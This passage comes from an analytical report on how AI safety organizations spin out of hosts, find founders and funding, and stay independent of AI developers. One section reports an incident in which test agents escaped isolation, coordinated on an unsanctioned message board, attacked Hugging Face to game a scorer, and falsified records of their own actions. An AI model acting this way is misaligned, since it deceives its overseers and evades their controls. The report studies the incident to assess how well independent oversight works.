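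This is useful advice for anyone with an idea and no team, but Snodin did not report how many of the 19 ideas it applied to. The team's method may also have favoured this finding. Nobody is committed to an idea on a list, so the obvious next step is to offer it to people who already have jobs and equipment. An agenda that comes with a committed researcher, as Apollo's did, is a different case. Adoption also requires a team with time to spare, and FAR.AI was short of staff for its own agendas that year. The finding is also only about where an agenda should start, and an agenda can move later, as model testing did when it moved from ARC to a separate organization.

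The team did not try seeking out experienced entrepreneurs from outside effective altruism, putting great effort into persuading a few outstanding candidates, or designing projects around particular founders. It also did not run a cohort, in which would-be founders train together and try out possible partners. Charity Entrepreneurship has used cohorts to incubate more than 50 charities across different causes since 2018, and those charities have raised over $68 million. It also recommends ideas to its founders, so starting from a list of ideas can evidently work. It is less clear whether this can work in AI safety, because Snodin thought founders needed a lot of specialist knowledge.

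### The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project

The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project, an earlier programme, had run into some of the same problems. From April 2020 to May 2021, it tested ways to start organizations that would benefit humanity's long-term future, including by reducing risks from AI. Open Philanthropy funded it, and the Centre for Effective Altruism was its fiscal sponsor. It used about two FTE-years of staff time and $300,000.

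More than 250 people who saw themselves as actual or possible founders answered its surveys. Fewer than 25 had a strong record in both entrepreneurship and work on the long-term future.

The project then ran a part-time fellowship for ten people over ten weeks. Nine finished, working in seven groups, five of which applied for up to $100,000 each. Funders made three offers, but two of the recipients were unlikely to accept. The third took $53,000 for six months to study practical safety measures such as cleaner air and preparations for nuclear war. The fellowship cost about $80,000 and took about 1,300 hours of staff and advisers' time, and no AI safety organization came out of it.

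In another pilot, the staff picked 15 ideas and found a respected adviser for each. They approached 50 possible founders, and about a quarter applied. Only one adviser got as far as assessing candidates, because most of the other ideas needed more work or their advisers lost interest. In this pilot, willing founders were easier to find than ideas ready for them. The staff came to think the best idea usually depended on who was available to carry it out.

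The project also advised three existing organizations on strategy. They rated the sessions as very useful, but Jade Leung, who ran the sessions, thought most of the discussions would have happened anyway. The ratings alone would have made the advice look like a success.

Its staff concluded that future incubators should specialize, and that the people running them should have founded organizations and worked in the relevant field. An1lam, a pseudonymous commenter, objected that requiring founders to have both kinds of experience was too strict, since people who had started successful effective altruism organizations often had never started one before. The commenter also thought the staff exaggerated the risk of doing harm. Leung replied that few people were ready to start something substantial immediately, and suggested bringing promising people in-house as one remedy. Her colleague added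 that the project had been trying to learn rather than to maximize early successes, which partly excuses the low yield.

The project closed mainly because two of its three leaders left and the third didn't want to run it alone. Like the later team at Rethink Priorities, it stopped before it could try an improved version of its programme.

### Programmes for technical founders

Some newer programmes choose founders who already have an idea. Catalyze Impact ran its first programme in London in the winter of 2024–25. More than 200 people applied, and 11 organizations took part. According to Catalyze Impact, the organizations' plans range from automating safety research to protecting whistleblowers at AI companies.

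Eleven organizations is a far better yield than one, but Catalyze did not create all of them. TamperSec, which is developing a box that detects physical tampering with AI hardware, had been working full time since September 2024. It also had support from Impact Academy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the start-up programme Entrepreneur First. Each supporter could reasonably count TamperSec as a success, so adding up programmes' totals would exaggerate how many organizations they started.

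Catalyze's proposal, *AI safety research organization incubator pilot program*, set a target of attracting at least eight researchers and eight entrepreneurs, presumably so that they could team up. Afterwards, at least seven of the 11 organizations listed only one founder. It also set a target for at least 30% of the organizations, or four of the 11, to raise more than $1 million each within a year. Most were seeking between $50,000 and $700,000, and only TamperSec named a figure above $1 million.

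Catalyze says some of the 11 have received initial funding through its network, but it does not seem to have published the total. According to Catalyze Impact's *AI safety seed funding network*, donors can join if they can give $15,000 a year, and investors if they have $20,000. Luthien, which is building tools to control untrustworthy AI, wanted $500,000. It would need 34 donors giving $15,000 each to raise that, so a young organization probably still has to convince a large funder.

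| Programme | Intake | What started | Money | Known survival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project fellowship, 2020 | 10 fellows | One funded research project | $53,000 for that project | Not published |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | About 300 ideas | One project with outside founders, one in-house | About $65,000 for the outside project | Not published |
| Catalyze Impact, 2024–25 | Over 200 applicants | 11 organizations, some already under way | Total not published | At least two active in late 2025 |

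The two survivors in the last row are Luthien, which had one full-time employee in September 2025, and TamperSec, which *AI safety undervalues founders* listed among venture-backed start-ups in November 2025. Others may well be active too. Nobody seems to have published a list of the surviving organizations, though Catalyze could compile one quickly.

Participants told Catalyze that the programme had either made it possible to found their organization or saved them 11 months on average. They know their own plans best, but their answers may be generous because they had just received free help and introductions to funders. Following the applicants who narrowly missed a place would be a better test. If many of them founded similar organizations anyway, the programme would deserve less credit. With more than 200 applicants, Catalyze probably had enough near misses to try this.

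The same problem affects Ryan Kidd's training programme, MATS. By its own count, about 10% of those who took part before 2025 have founded AI safety organizations, which is impressive for a programme that mainly trains researchers. But MATS accepted a third of applicants in summer 2022 and only 4.3% in summer 2025, so it increasingly selects people who might have done well without it. When a critic claimed that the quality of participants had fallen, Kidd cited the acceptance rate and said that mentors' ratings and test scores had risen. The critic replied that strong programming skills were not what mattered, and that many participants could not explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd disputed this too. The acceptance rate cannot settle their disagreement, because it was about what the programme should produce.

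### Which people are hardest to find

Surveys of employers give some idea of whether a departing team could find the staff it needs. Kidd's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* draws on 31 interviews from early 2024 with people including senior researchers, leaders of organizations, funders and policy experts. It divides the people the interviewees wanted into three main types: iterators, who run experiments on an established agenda; connectors, who create new lines of research; and amplifiers, who manage people and projects.

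MATS found that technical organizations with fewer than ten FTE most wanted iterators, while those with 10 to 30 most wanted amplifiers, who can manage others. If an organization of 24 splits in half, each half will have 12 people and still be in the size range where managers are most in demand. If the host has only one good manager, one half will have to look for another while other organizations of its size are doing the same.

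For a newer report, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. The main shortage was senior researchers who could supervise others. Even an organization with money can only take on as many juniors as its senior staff can train, so employers preferred people who needed little supervision, and they relied heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trusted. MATS described the report as a synthesis of impressions, with fewer interviews about governance than about technical research.

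This finding supports Hobbhahn's view that existing organizations grow slowly, but it weakens his case for founding new ones. A new organization also needs senior researchers, and if it takes them from existing teams, the field can supervise no more juniors than before. A spin-out could still help where internal headcount limits stop an organization from hiring people it could absorb, as happened at some large organizations in the interviews.

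Junior researchers are plentiful by comparison. As of spring 2026, 2,000 to 2,500 people were expected to finish technical fellowships that year, more than three times the number counted as working full time on technical AI safety in 2025. Experienced heads of operations are also commonly in short supply. Employers complain that candidates tend to have either experience or commitment to AI safety, but not both. Within months of leaving its host, a team may need a head of operations who has both.

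Some of these people are outside the field and struggle to get in. *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* reports interviews with experienced professionals who were making the move. Thirteen of them, with an average of 15 years of experience, called it the most complicated career change they had made. People who gave up earlier are probably missing from such samples, so the barriers could be worse than the interviews suggest.

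It is harder to say whether founders are scarce. Employers know which posts they cannot fill, but they do not advertise for founders of other organizations, and no incubator appears to have published evidence that it lacks good founders. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd argued that the field gives researchers more prestige, better pay and better access to advisers than founders, which discourages people from starting organizations. He also thought that funders had sometimes deliberately held back young organizations. These are a founder's impressions, and he gave no figure for how many people had been discouraged.

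Kidd's own examples suggest that founders and senior researchers are often the same people. He noted that many successful founders, including Beth Barnes, Adam Gleave and Marius Hobbhahn, worked in research-heavy roles. His critic went further, arguing that the best organizations came from people who had developed their own understanding of the problem, usually by writing about it in public. A MATS staff member similarly observed of the survey results that one connector with a new agenda usually founds an organization and everyone else iterates.

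Present evidence suggests that researchers who can supervise are the scarcest, followed by experienced managers. A shortage of founders is plausible mainly because founders come from the same small group. MATS trains people for these jobs, so it has an interest in what the field needs. However, its main finding, that employers cannot absorb many juniors, goes against the interest of a programme that trains them.

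These shortages may change as AI does more of the work. Most technical organizations that MATS interviewed expected connectors to become more valuable within two years because AI would run more of the experiments. That would favour small teams with original agendas, and a spin-out might cost less if it needed fewer engineers. But MATS told a commenter that it had not formally checked how well the forecasts in the 2024 report had held up.

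### How many people and organizations there are

About 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in September 2025, according to an estimate covering 115 organizations and research groups. Around 600 did technical work and 500 did other work, such as policy and advocacy. In 2022, the estimates were 300 for technical work and 100 for other work.

Since 2010, the number of technical organizations has grown by about 24% a year and their staff by about 21%. New organizations have therefore accounted for roughly all of the growth in staff, and the average organization has shrunk slightly, to about nine people in 2025. A split at that size is expensive, as the invented example with 12 posts showed.

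The count is rough, because most of the figures are guesses based on organizations' websites. It lists Apart Research twice, with ten people in one entry and 40 in the other. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, wrote that the center had about 18 technical staff, not the ten listed. Commenters also noticed that many Chinese groups were missing, and thought the count might have overlooked dozens of organizations.

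It is also weak evidence about survival. Only three of the 70 technical entries had closed, a surprisingly low number for such young organizations, but a search for AI safety organizations in 2025 will mostly find those that still have a website. Groups that failed after a year or two are likely to be missing, and a team wondering how risky it is to leave its host most needs to know about them.

### Did funding improve?

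In December 2023, Snodin expected funding for projects on AI risk to improve significantly in roughly one to two years. He advised people who wanted to run an incubator to first get experience founding things and be ready when funding improved.

He was right about the direction but slightly early. By November 2025 there were several incubators for AI safety, including Catalyze Impact, Seldon Lab and the Constellation Incubator, and FAR.AI had secured large new commitments, but Kidd was still complaining about cautious funders. The largest increase came in 2026, when Coefficient Giving expanded.

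Founders can now get the kind of support that Snodin's team could not offer. The funding platform Manifund (2026) advertised a 12-week programme in Berkeley for people starting companies, with $100,000 and a SAFE, a contract that usually gives an investor shares at a later funding round. Its sales pitch promised "vast torrents of philanthropic funding" from Anthropic employees and the OpenAI Foundation, but that money had yet to arrive. The programme only began in July 2026, so it has no record to judge.

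Despite more funding, only 30 to 60 people worldwide were assessing AI safety grants in the spring of 2026, and they still have to find founders who know the subject and can run an organization. A team leaving a host organization has an advantage over unknown founders who picked an idea from a list, because funders can ask the host how the team's leader has managed people.

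## Boards, funders and access: how independent separated organizations are

An organization that has left its host may still depend on others for money, AI models and permission to publish. Incorporating settles only some of the questions that give a fair idea of its independence: who funds it, who sits on its board, who can dismiss its leader, who gives it access to AI models, and who can block its publications.

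| Question | What a new legal entity changes | METR in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who pays? | The host no longer receives the money, but the donors may be the same | Donors, plus a small government contract |
| Who sits on the board? | New directors replace the host's | Directors include two former METR executives |
| Who can dismiss the leader? | The new board takes over this power | METR's board |
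| Who grants access to models? | Nothing | AI developers |
| Who can block publication? | The host loses its veto, but a developer keeps any rights it has negotiated | It depends on each agreement |

The last two questions hardly matter for a theory group such as ARC, but for an evaluator they may matter more than the other three.

### METR's money and board

METR takes no money from AI companies. It relies mainly on donations and names more than a dozen supporters, including the Audacious Project (a funding initiative at TED), Schmidt Sciences and the Pew Charitable Trusts. It also earns a small amount from advising the European AI Office.

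METR has tightened its rule on donations from AI company employees. In an earlier appeal for donations (*elizabethbarnes's quick takes*), Beth Barnes said METR was open to gifts from employees who were not senior decision-makers, if such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now says in *Why donate?* that it cannot accept anything given by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

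The main exception is free use of models, which developers otherwise sell by the token, a small unit of text. METR used about $400,000 worth of free tokens in six days when it investigated an incident at OpenAI. It could have paid for them from the $71 million it had just raised. But it can't use donations to buy access to an unreleased model, so it depends entirely on developers for that.

METR's board includes Emma Abele, its former executive director, and Rajiv Dattani, its former chief operating officer. They know the organization well, but they would be judging a former colleague if the board considered dismissing the chief executive. Directors with existing ties to the organization are common after a spin-out. Adam Gleave, for example, sits on the Safe AI Forum's board.

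### The objection that everyone knows everyone

In a forum discussion after METR left ARC, one commenter doubted that METR could be the independent evaluator that Anthropic had promised to find. Open Philanthropy had recommended about $1.5 million for ARC in 2022. Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, who advised ARC Evals, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic. The commenter still could not think of a better-placed candidate.

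The objection became more serious in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing evaluators such as METR inside AI companies and compared them to bank supervisors. Gyges (2026) concluded in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares an office building with some of them. Gyges argued that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have to withdraw, and that METR should hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly.

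Gyges also traced $10 million of METR's recent funding to a programme at RAND, a research institute. RAND had received the money from Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspected a tacit understanding that the money would go to METR but admitted having no proof. If the $10 million is part of the $71 million, it is about a seventh of the total, and METR could probably manage without it.

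*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) made a broader version of the complaint. It mapped the links among AI companies, charities connected with effective altruism and the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organizations. The chief executive of Guidelight, one of the members Bak-Coleman examined, had worked at OpenAI, at a university centre with effective altruist funding and at the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy. Bak-Coleman asked how people would react if oil companies' investors paid for the groups that assessed oil companies. These links can't show that anybody changed a finding, and Bak-Coleman said the argument was about the structure and how it looks to the public, not about individuals' intentions.

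Barnes's appeal for donations contains the best reply, although she wrote it before these two critiques. To judge developers' increasingly complicated safety arguments, METR needs people who might otherwise work for those developers, and it has to compete with the companies' salaries. Anyone with the right knowledge is likely to have friends or former colleagues at an AI company. Barnes also acknowledged that METR has conflicting incentives, including free model access.

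METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, has a sensible test. Staff write down the details of a possible conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. The weakness is that METR's own staff guess what the outsider would think. An external review of the kind Gyges proposed would fix that and cost little compared with METR's budget, but experts without such conflicts would still be scarce.

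None of these ties began with the spin-out, and leaving ARC could not have removed them. But separation prevented a worse tie, because ARC's director, Paul Christiano, has since joined the board of the charity that controls OpenAI.

### Six days inside OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then invited outsiders to examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed public record of how an evaluator works under a developer's terms.

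Two METR staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whom METR hired as a contractor. They had agreed to spend two days at OpenAI, but after they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had around 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning during the first two visits and about 1,300 by the end. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment apart from free tokens.

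The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had set up an unsanctioned message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Some agents also practised falsifying the records of their own actions, and the investigators found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts.

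OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions in advance. Six resembled questions that METR had recommended in July for investigations of this kind. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. That was worth asking, though the answer shifts some of the blame to the outside researchers who built the test. The agreed questions left out three topics METR had recommended: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

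The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies. The period under study ended on 13 July, although agents went on to compromise OpenAI's own systems after that date, and had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. Within these limits, there was still much that the investigators could not check:

- They could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had locked it away, reportedly even from its own researchers.
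- They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request each set of data.
- They could not read everything. They left much of the analysis to another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which made mistakes and tended to take the agents' side. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

The time limit made the last problem worse. METR thought it could not have done the investigation entirely by hand in the time it had. A larger team with several months could have read more of the transcripts itself.

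OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of its scope and terms. OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, whereas METR's private report to OpenAI had over 100. METR stated that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the published report notes.

METR knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It acknowledged that this affected its judgement calls while drafting, editing and negotiating over redactions, though it stood by its substantive findings. This caution came from METR's need for access to future incidents, not from any clause in the agreement, and a new board or different donors would not have removed it.

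Commenters on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, disagreed about whether to call the work independent. One said no other industry would use the word for a report that its subject could edit, and blamed OpenAI for its terms rather than the investigators for accepting them. This commenter wanted the law to require an investigation after any sufficiently serious incident, with access like that of the US agency that investigates plane crashes. Another critic thought the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow. Others replied that OpenAI had let the team return twice, and that the report was much better than having only the company's account.

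The report contains findings that embarrassed OpenAI, so the company did not simply dictate its conclusions. But OpenAI chose the dates and had to agree to every question, which may affect what the public learns more than editing does. OpenAI did not end the relationship afterwards. In October, METR published results from a three-week test in which one of its employees and one from Redwood found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. METR and OpenAI may have arranged that work before the August report, so it is only modest evidence that METR can criticize a developer and keep its access.

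### Closer access or more distance

METR has more right to publish now than it did during its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explained that confidentiality agreements covered that work and that METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found. METR asked people not to call the tests audits.

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced a much closer arrangement. According to the Ukrainian report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up the right to veto what they publish. It can still require them to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and model design details, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

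Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that outsiders should examine a company's safety-relevant information in confidence and report their conclusions, because publishing some of it would help malicious people or competitors. It also says evaluators should own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial condition fairly well, but operational independence is harder for a team that works on Anthropic's laptops in Anthropic's offices.

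Better access has not always meant that the public sees more.

| METR's work | What METR could examine | What the company could do | What the company did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI incident, August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts, with staff available for questions | Remove non-public information | Removed some details and limited quotations |
| Review of part of Anthropic's risk report, October 2026 | The internal report only | Veto the review or remove any part | Removed nothing |
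| AI's effect on the speed of Anthropic's research, November 2026 | Extensive internal evidence | Remove non-public information | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The October review had the most restrictive formal terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explained that Anthropic could have blocked the review entirely but used none of its powers, and that the reviewers changed no conclusion while Anthropic checked the text. But the reviewers had seen only Anthropic's own report, so there was presumably less to hide.

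METR saw far more information for the November assessment but was allowed to publish far less. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but not most of the evidence behind them. Anthropic said the removals were meant to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That is a respectable reason, and METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But readers have to take METR's word for much of the rest, which makes its conflicts of interest more important.

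Cotra, who took part in the OpenAI investigation, argued in a personal capacity that talk of auditing was premature (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). Cotra's reasons were that there were no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and that companies rarely made claims precise enough to verify. Unlike accountants, who can apply a published standard, AI evaluators still have to rely heavily on judgement. Cotra wanted more of the evidence made public so that other researchers could dispute those judgements.

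The case for evaluators working closely with developers is still strong. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents like the one at Hugging Face, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. It called for evaluators to have the same access as employees, check specific safety claims and report publicly on each. METR's experience at OpenAI supports this, since each extra visit led it to expand and revise its findings substantially. Apollo would benefit commercially if developers took its advice, but that doesn't make its argument wrong.

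Apollo's own pilot in 2026 places six evaluators inside OpenAI for four months. If they work full time, that is 24 person-months of work, compared with at most 18 days for the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Four months is long enough for them to follow a model through several stages of training and learn which questions to ask. It is also long enough for them to get used to the company's way of seeing things, or to start thinking of its staff as colleagues they would rather not embarrass.

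Apollo published norms on security, scientific communication and conflicts of interest in November 2025, when it was still a sponsored project of Rethink Priorities. Two months later it became a company that hopes to sell monitoring tools to some of the developers it tests. One in three of its directors has a special duty to the mission. For the pilot, the most useful rules would keep the evaluators inside OpenAI away from Apollo's sales staff and let them publish an unwelcome result even if Apollo lost a contract over it.

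An evaluator should probably accept close access if it can publish its conclusions and disclose what the developer removed. Distance protects its judgement, but an evaluator that sees only what a company chooses to write down has little evidence to assess. It can limit the risks of close access by rotating its staff and asking colleagues who have never worked at the developer to review the draft. Only a binding contract or a law would address Gyges's objection that a company can end a voluntary arrangement whenever it likes.

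### One funder behind many organizations

A spin-out can also end up depending on a dominant donor instead of its host. Coefficient Giving funds much of the field, including organizations that left a host and others that never had one.

| Organization | Known support from Coefficient Giving | Other income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | About $48 million since 2022 | Other donors and commissioned research |
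| FAR.AI | $28.7 million over three years | At least four other principal supporters |
| Redwood Research | More than $70 million over two years | Not compared here |
| MATS | At least $3.4 million in 2024 | About $2.9 million in other cash donations that year |
| METR | $10 million, indirectly through RAND | Most of the $71 million raised in six months of 2026 |

The MATS figure comes from its *Financial Transparency*, which lists about $6.2 million in cash donations for 2024. Coefficient gave more than half of that. MATS also received free model use from Anthropic. METR, the exception in the table, shows that a well-known evaluator can raise a large budget from many sources, but a less famous team could find this much harder.

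Commissioned work is another way to reduce dependence on a donor, but it can create a different conflict of interest. Epoch AI's *Support us* page lists model evaluations for the developer xAI in 2025 and a small pilot for Anthropic in 2024. METR would refuse payment for such work. METR was also a client of Epoch, which worked on a software engineering benchmark for it in 2025, so the two evaluators are not fully independent of each other.

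After an organization separates, its main funder replaces only part of the supervision that the host provided. The funder reads plans and budgets, compares the organization with others in the field, and can attach conditions to a grant or refuse to renew it. The funder's staff may understand the research better than the organization's directors do. But a host's board can overrule a bad plan or replace a leader at any time, while a funder that has just made a three-year grant may have little contact until the organization seeks another one.

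Coefficient Giving seems wary of putting its staff on other organizations' boards. Its conflict-of-interest policy allows this under certain conditions, but generally encourages staff to attend as observers or give detailed feedback instead. This keeps the funder from controlling the groups it funds, but a new organization can't count on Coefficient to replace the experienced directors it lost by leaving its host. Epoch staff left to found Mechanize, which showed that a large grant gives a funder little control over what staff do next.

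A funder can have more influence than it intends. If most groups in a field apply to the same few grantmakers, their leaders will learn what those grantmakers like and plan accordingly, even if no one tells them to. One mistaken judgement could then harm several agendas that look independent because they belong to separate charities. Multi-agenda organizations have this weakness too, but their boards, unlike donors, have a legal duty to supervise the work.

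Coefficient Giving is trying to attract donors besides Good Ventures, the foundation of its original backers. In 2025 it directed over $200 million from other sources, more than twice as much as the year before, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. This makes its grants less dependent on one fortune, but it adds little variety of judgement if the same staff recommend where the money goes.

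The new money may also come from the companies that evaluators study. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Stan pointed out that the budget for scrutinizing AI companies would then rise and fall with their value. A single critical report is unlikely to move a share price enough to affect an evaluator's next grant, but a general fall in AI valuations could affect it, and might come just when the companies were cutting their own safety teams.

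### Safety teams inside OpenAI

A safety team inside an AI company has the least independence. The company pays it, chooses its leader, controls its access to models and decides what it can publish. But the team can see problems early and may be able to change how a model is trained, which no outside evaluator can do.

In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over in the interim. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research lead. A merger like this may help safety researchers influence a model while it is still in training. But the same executive is now responsible for both safety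 findings and the research projects they might delay. An AI safety charity with several agendas faces a milder form of this conflict, because it doesn't earn money by releasing what it tests.

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. The three disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages to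 staff about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

It is unclear from the public accounts who was right. A company needs to protect secrets even from people who mean well, and an employee can break a reasonable rule while doing useful work. But evaluators rely on employees to tell them where to look, and those employees may now hesitate. METR's separate board protects METR's staff from dismissal by a developer, but it cannot protect an OpenAI employee who answers their questions. An access agreement should therefore state in advance which employees may speak to the evaluator and what they may share.

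## Studies of spin-offs and team size in business and science

AI safety has produced only a handful of separations, but listed companies have spun off hundreds of divisions, and researchers have compared the results using share prices and company accounts. In a corporate spin-off, the parent company gives its shareholders shares in the division in proportion to what they already own. The shareholders then own the same two businesses as before, but under separate managers and boards. If the two sets of shares are together worth more than the old ones, investors presumably expect the separation to do some good.

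### Unrelated and related businesses

A spin-off can make a company more valuable without improving its focus, for example by lowering taxes, giving investors clearer accounts or making either half easier to take over. These benefits can arise whether or not the two businesses are related. Focus should matter most when they are unrelated, because the same managers then have to understand two quite different subjects. Researchers therefore compare the gains from separating unrelated businesses with the gains from separating related ones, and treat the difference as a rough measure of the value of focus.

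Daley, Mehrotra and Sivakumar (1997), in *Corporate focus and value creation*, made this comparison for 85 American spin-offs from 1975 to 1991. They counted two businesses as unrelated if the first two digits of their official industry codes differed. They mainly measured the abnormal return, which is the change in the parent's share price beyond what the market's movements would predict. Hynninen (2023), a student thesis on Nordic spin-offs, reports their average abnormal returns over the two days up to the announcement as 4.3% for unrelated businesses and 1.4% for related ones. The gain for related businesses was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the averages imply only about 26 such cases.

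Operating performance also improved only when the businesses were unrelated, and the gain was in the parent company, not the spun-off division. If the same holds for research agendas, a spin-out would mainly help the host, although its advocates usually expect it to help the departing team.

*Firm performance and focus* (Desai and Jain, 1999) studied 155 American spin-offs from the same years, so the two samples probably share many cases. It measured focus by squaring each division's share of sales and adding the results, so a company with two equal divisions scores 0.5 and one with a single business scores 1. When a spin-off raised the score, the parent's shares gained 4.45% around the announcement, compared with 2.17% for other spin-offs. Over the next three years, the parent and the spun-off company in these cases together earned shareholders 33.36% more than similar companies did. In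 the other cases they earned 14.34% less, though that shortfall could have been due to chance.

The main weakness of this comparison is that the two groups of companies differed before they split. In the other spin-offs, the departing divisions were already doing badly. Their operating cash flow averaged −9.64% the year before the split, against 3.56% for the divisions that left the more focused companies. Some parents were evidently getting rid of a weak division, and its later results are weak evidence about the effect of focus. An AI safety host could do the same with a team it had lost faith in, although hosts may be more likely to release teams that are doing well.

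### Later evidence on focus

*Value Creation Through Spin-Offs* (Veld and Veld-Merkoulova, 2008) pooled 26 studies of spin-off announcements, most of them American, and found an average gain of 3.02%. After adjusting for the size of the division, taxes and other differences, it found that separations of unrelated businesses gained another 1.34 percentage points. A company's statement that it was splitting in order to specialize made no reliable difference. Investors seem to have paid more attention to whether the businesses were related than to the company's stated reason for separating them.

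Another of their results casts doubt on the measure itself. When companies announced spin-offs, their share prices rose about one percentage point more if they later cancelled the spin-off than if they completed it. The difference is only weakly significant, but a cancelled spin-off cannot have made anyone more focused, so the gain on announcement must partly reflect something else, perhaps surprise.

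The evidence for long-term gains has also weakened. Early researchers treated each company's returns as independent, but the returns of companies that split at around the same time tend to rise and fall together, so the results looked more certain than they were. According to Veld and Veld-Merkoulova, studies that corrected for this found no reliable gain in the years after a spin-off, and Desai and Jain did not correct for it. In one American sample, a single company accounted for much of the apparent gain.

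Evidence from Europe is mixed. Veld and Veld-Merkoulova (2004), in *Do spin-offs really create value?*, studied 156 spin-offs in 15 countries. They found a clear advantage for unrelated businesses when the split was announced, but mostly no significant long-term gain. Hynninen found no such announcement advantage in the Nordic countries. The figures below are abnormal returns over two or three days around the announcement.

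| Sample | Unrelated businesses | Related businesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 85 US spin-offs, 1975–1991 | 4.3% | 1.4% |
| 144 US spin-offs, 1975–1991 | 4.45% | 2.17% |
| European spin-offs, 1987–2000, completed only | 3.57% | 0.76% |
| 134 Nordic spin-offs, 1995–2022 | 4.20% | 4.43% |

*European spin-offs* (Boreiko and Murgia, 2013) contradicts the American findings more directly. It compared 97 completed spin-offs in 12 countries with similar companies that had not split. Only the spun-off units showed lasting gains, mostly those that the parent had built itself or that were in a related business. Greater focus did not improve efficiency. An incubated AI safety agenda is more like a unit the parent built itself than one it bought, which makes the finding relevant here. But only 36 of the 97 spin-offs involved related businesses, so a few successful companies could have influenced the result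 considerably.

*Corporate Spin-Offs and Shareholders' Wealth* (Nazir and Chisti, 2023) reviews 89 works published between 1976 and 2021. It concludes that greater focus is the most widely supported explanation for shareholders' gains when a spin-off is announced, and that the long-term evidence is inconclusive. Since 82% of the empirical studies used North American data, the support for that explanation comes largely from one region.

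### Whether leaders make better decisions

Leaders of AI safety organizations have to divide money and people between agendas, much as companies divide investment between divisions. Some researchers have studied whether companies invest where the opportunities are. They usually estimate an industry's opportunities by Tobin's *q*, the market value of its companies divided by the cost of replacing their assets. A well-run company should invest more in divisions whose industries have a high *q*.

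Gertner, Powers and Scharfstein (2001), in *Learning about Internal Capital Markets from Corporate Spinoffs*, found that divisions' investment followed opportunities more closely after they left the parent company. Feldman (2016), in *Corporate Spin-Offs and Capital Allocation Decisions*, compared 196 parent companies that made 228 spin-offs between 1995 and 2010 with similar companies. The parents also invested more efficiently after the split, especially if they had run a moderate number of businesses. The improvement was greatest immediately afterwards and then faded. Feldman thought this improvement was most likely because leaders could give more attention to the remaining businesses.

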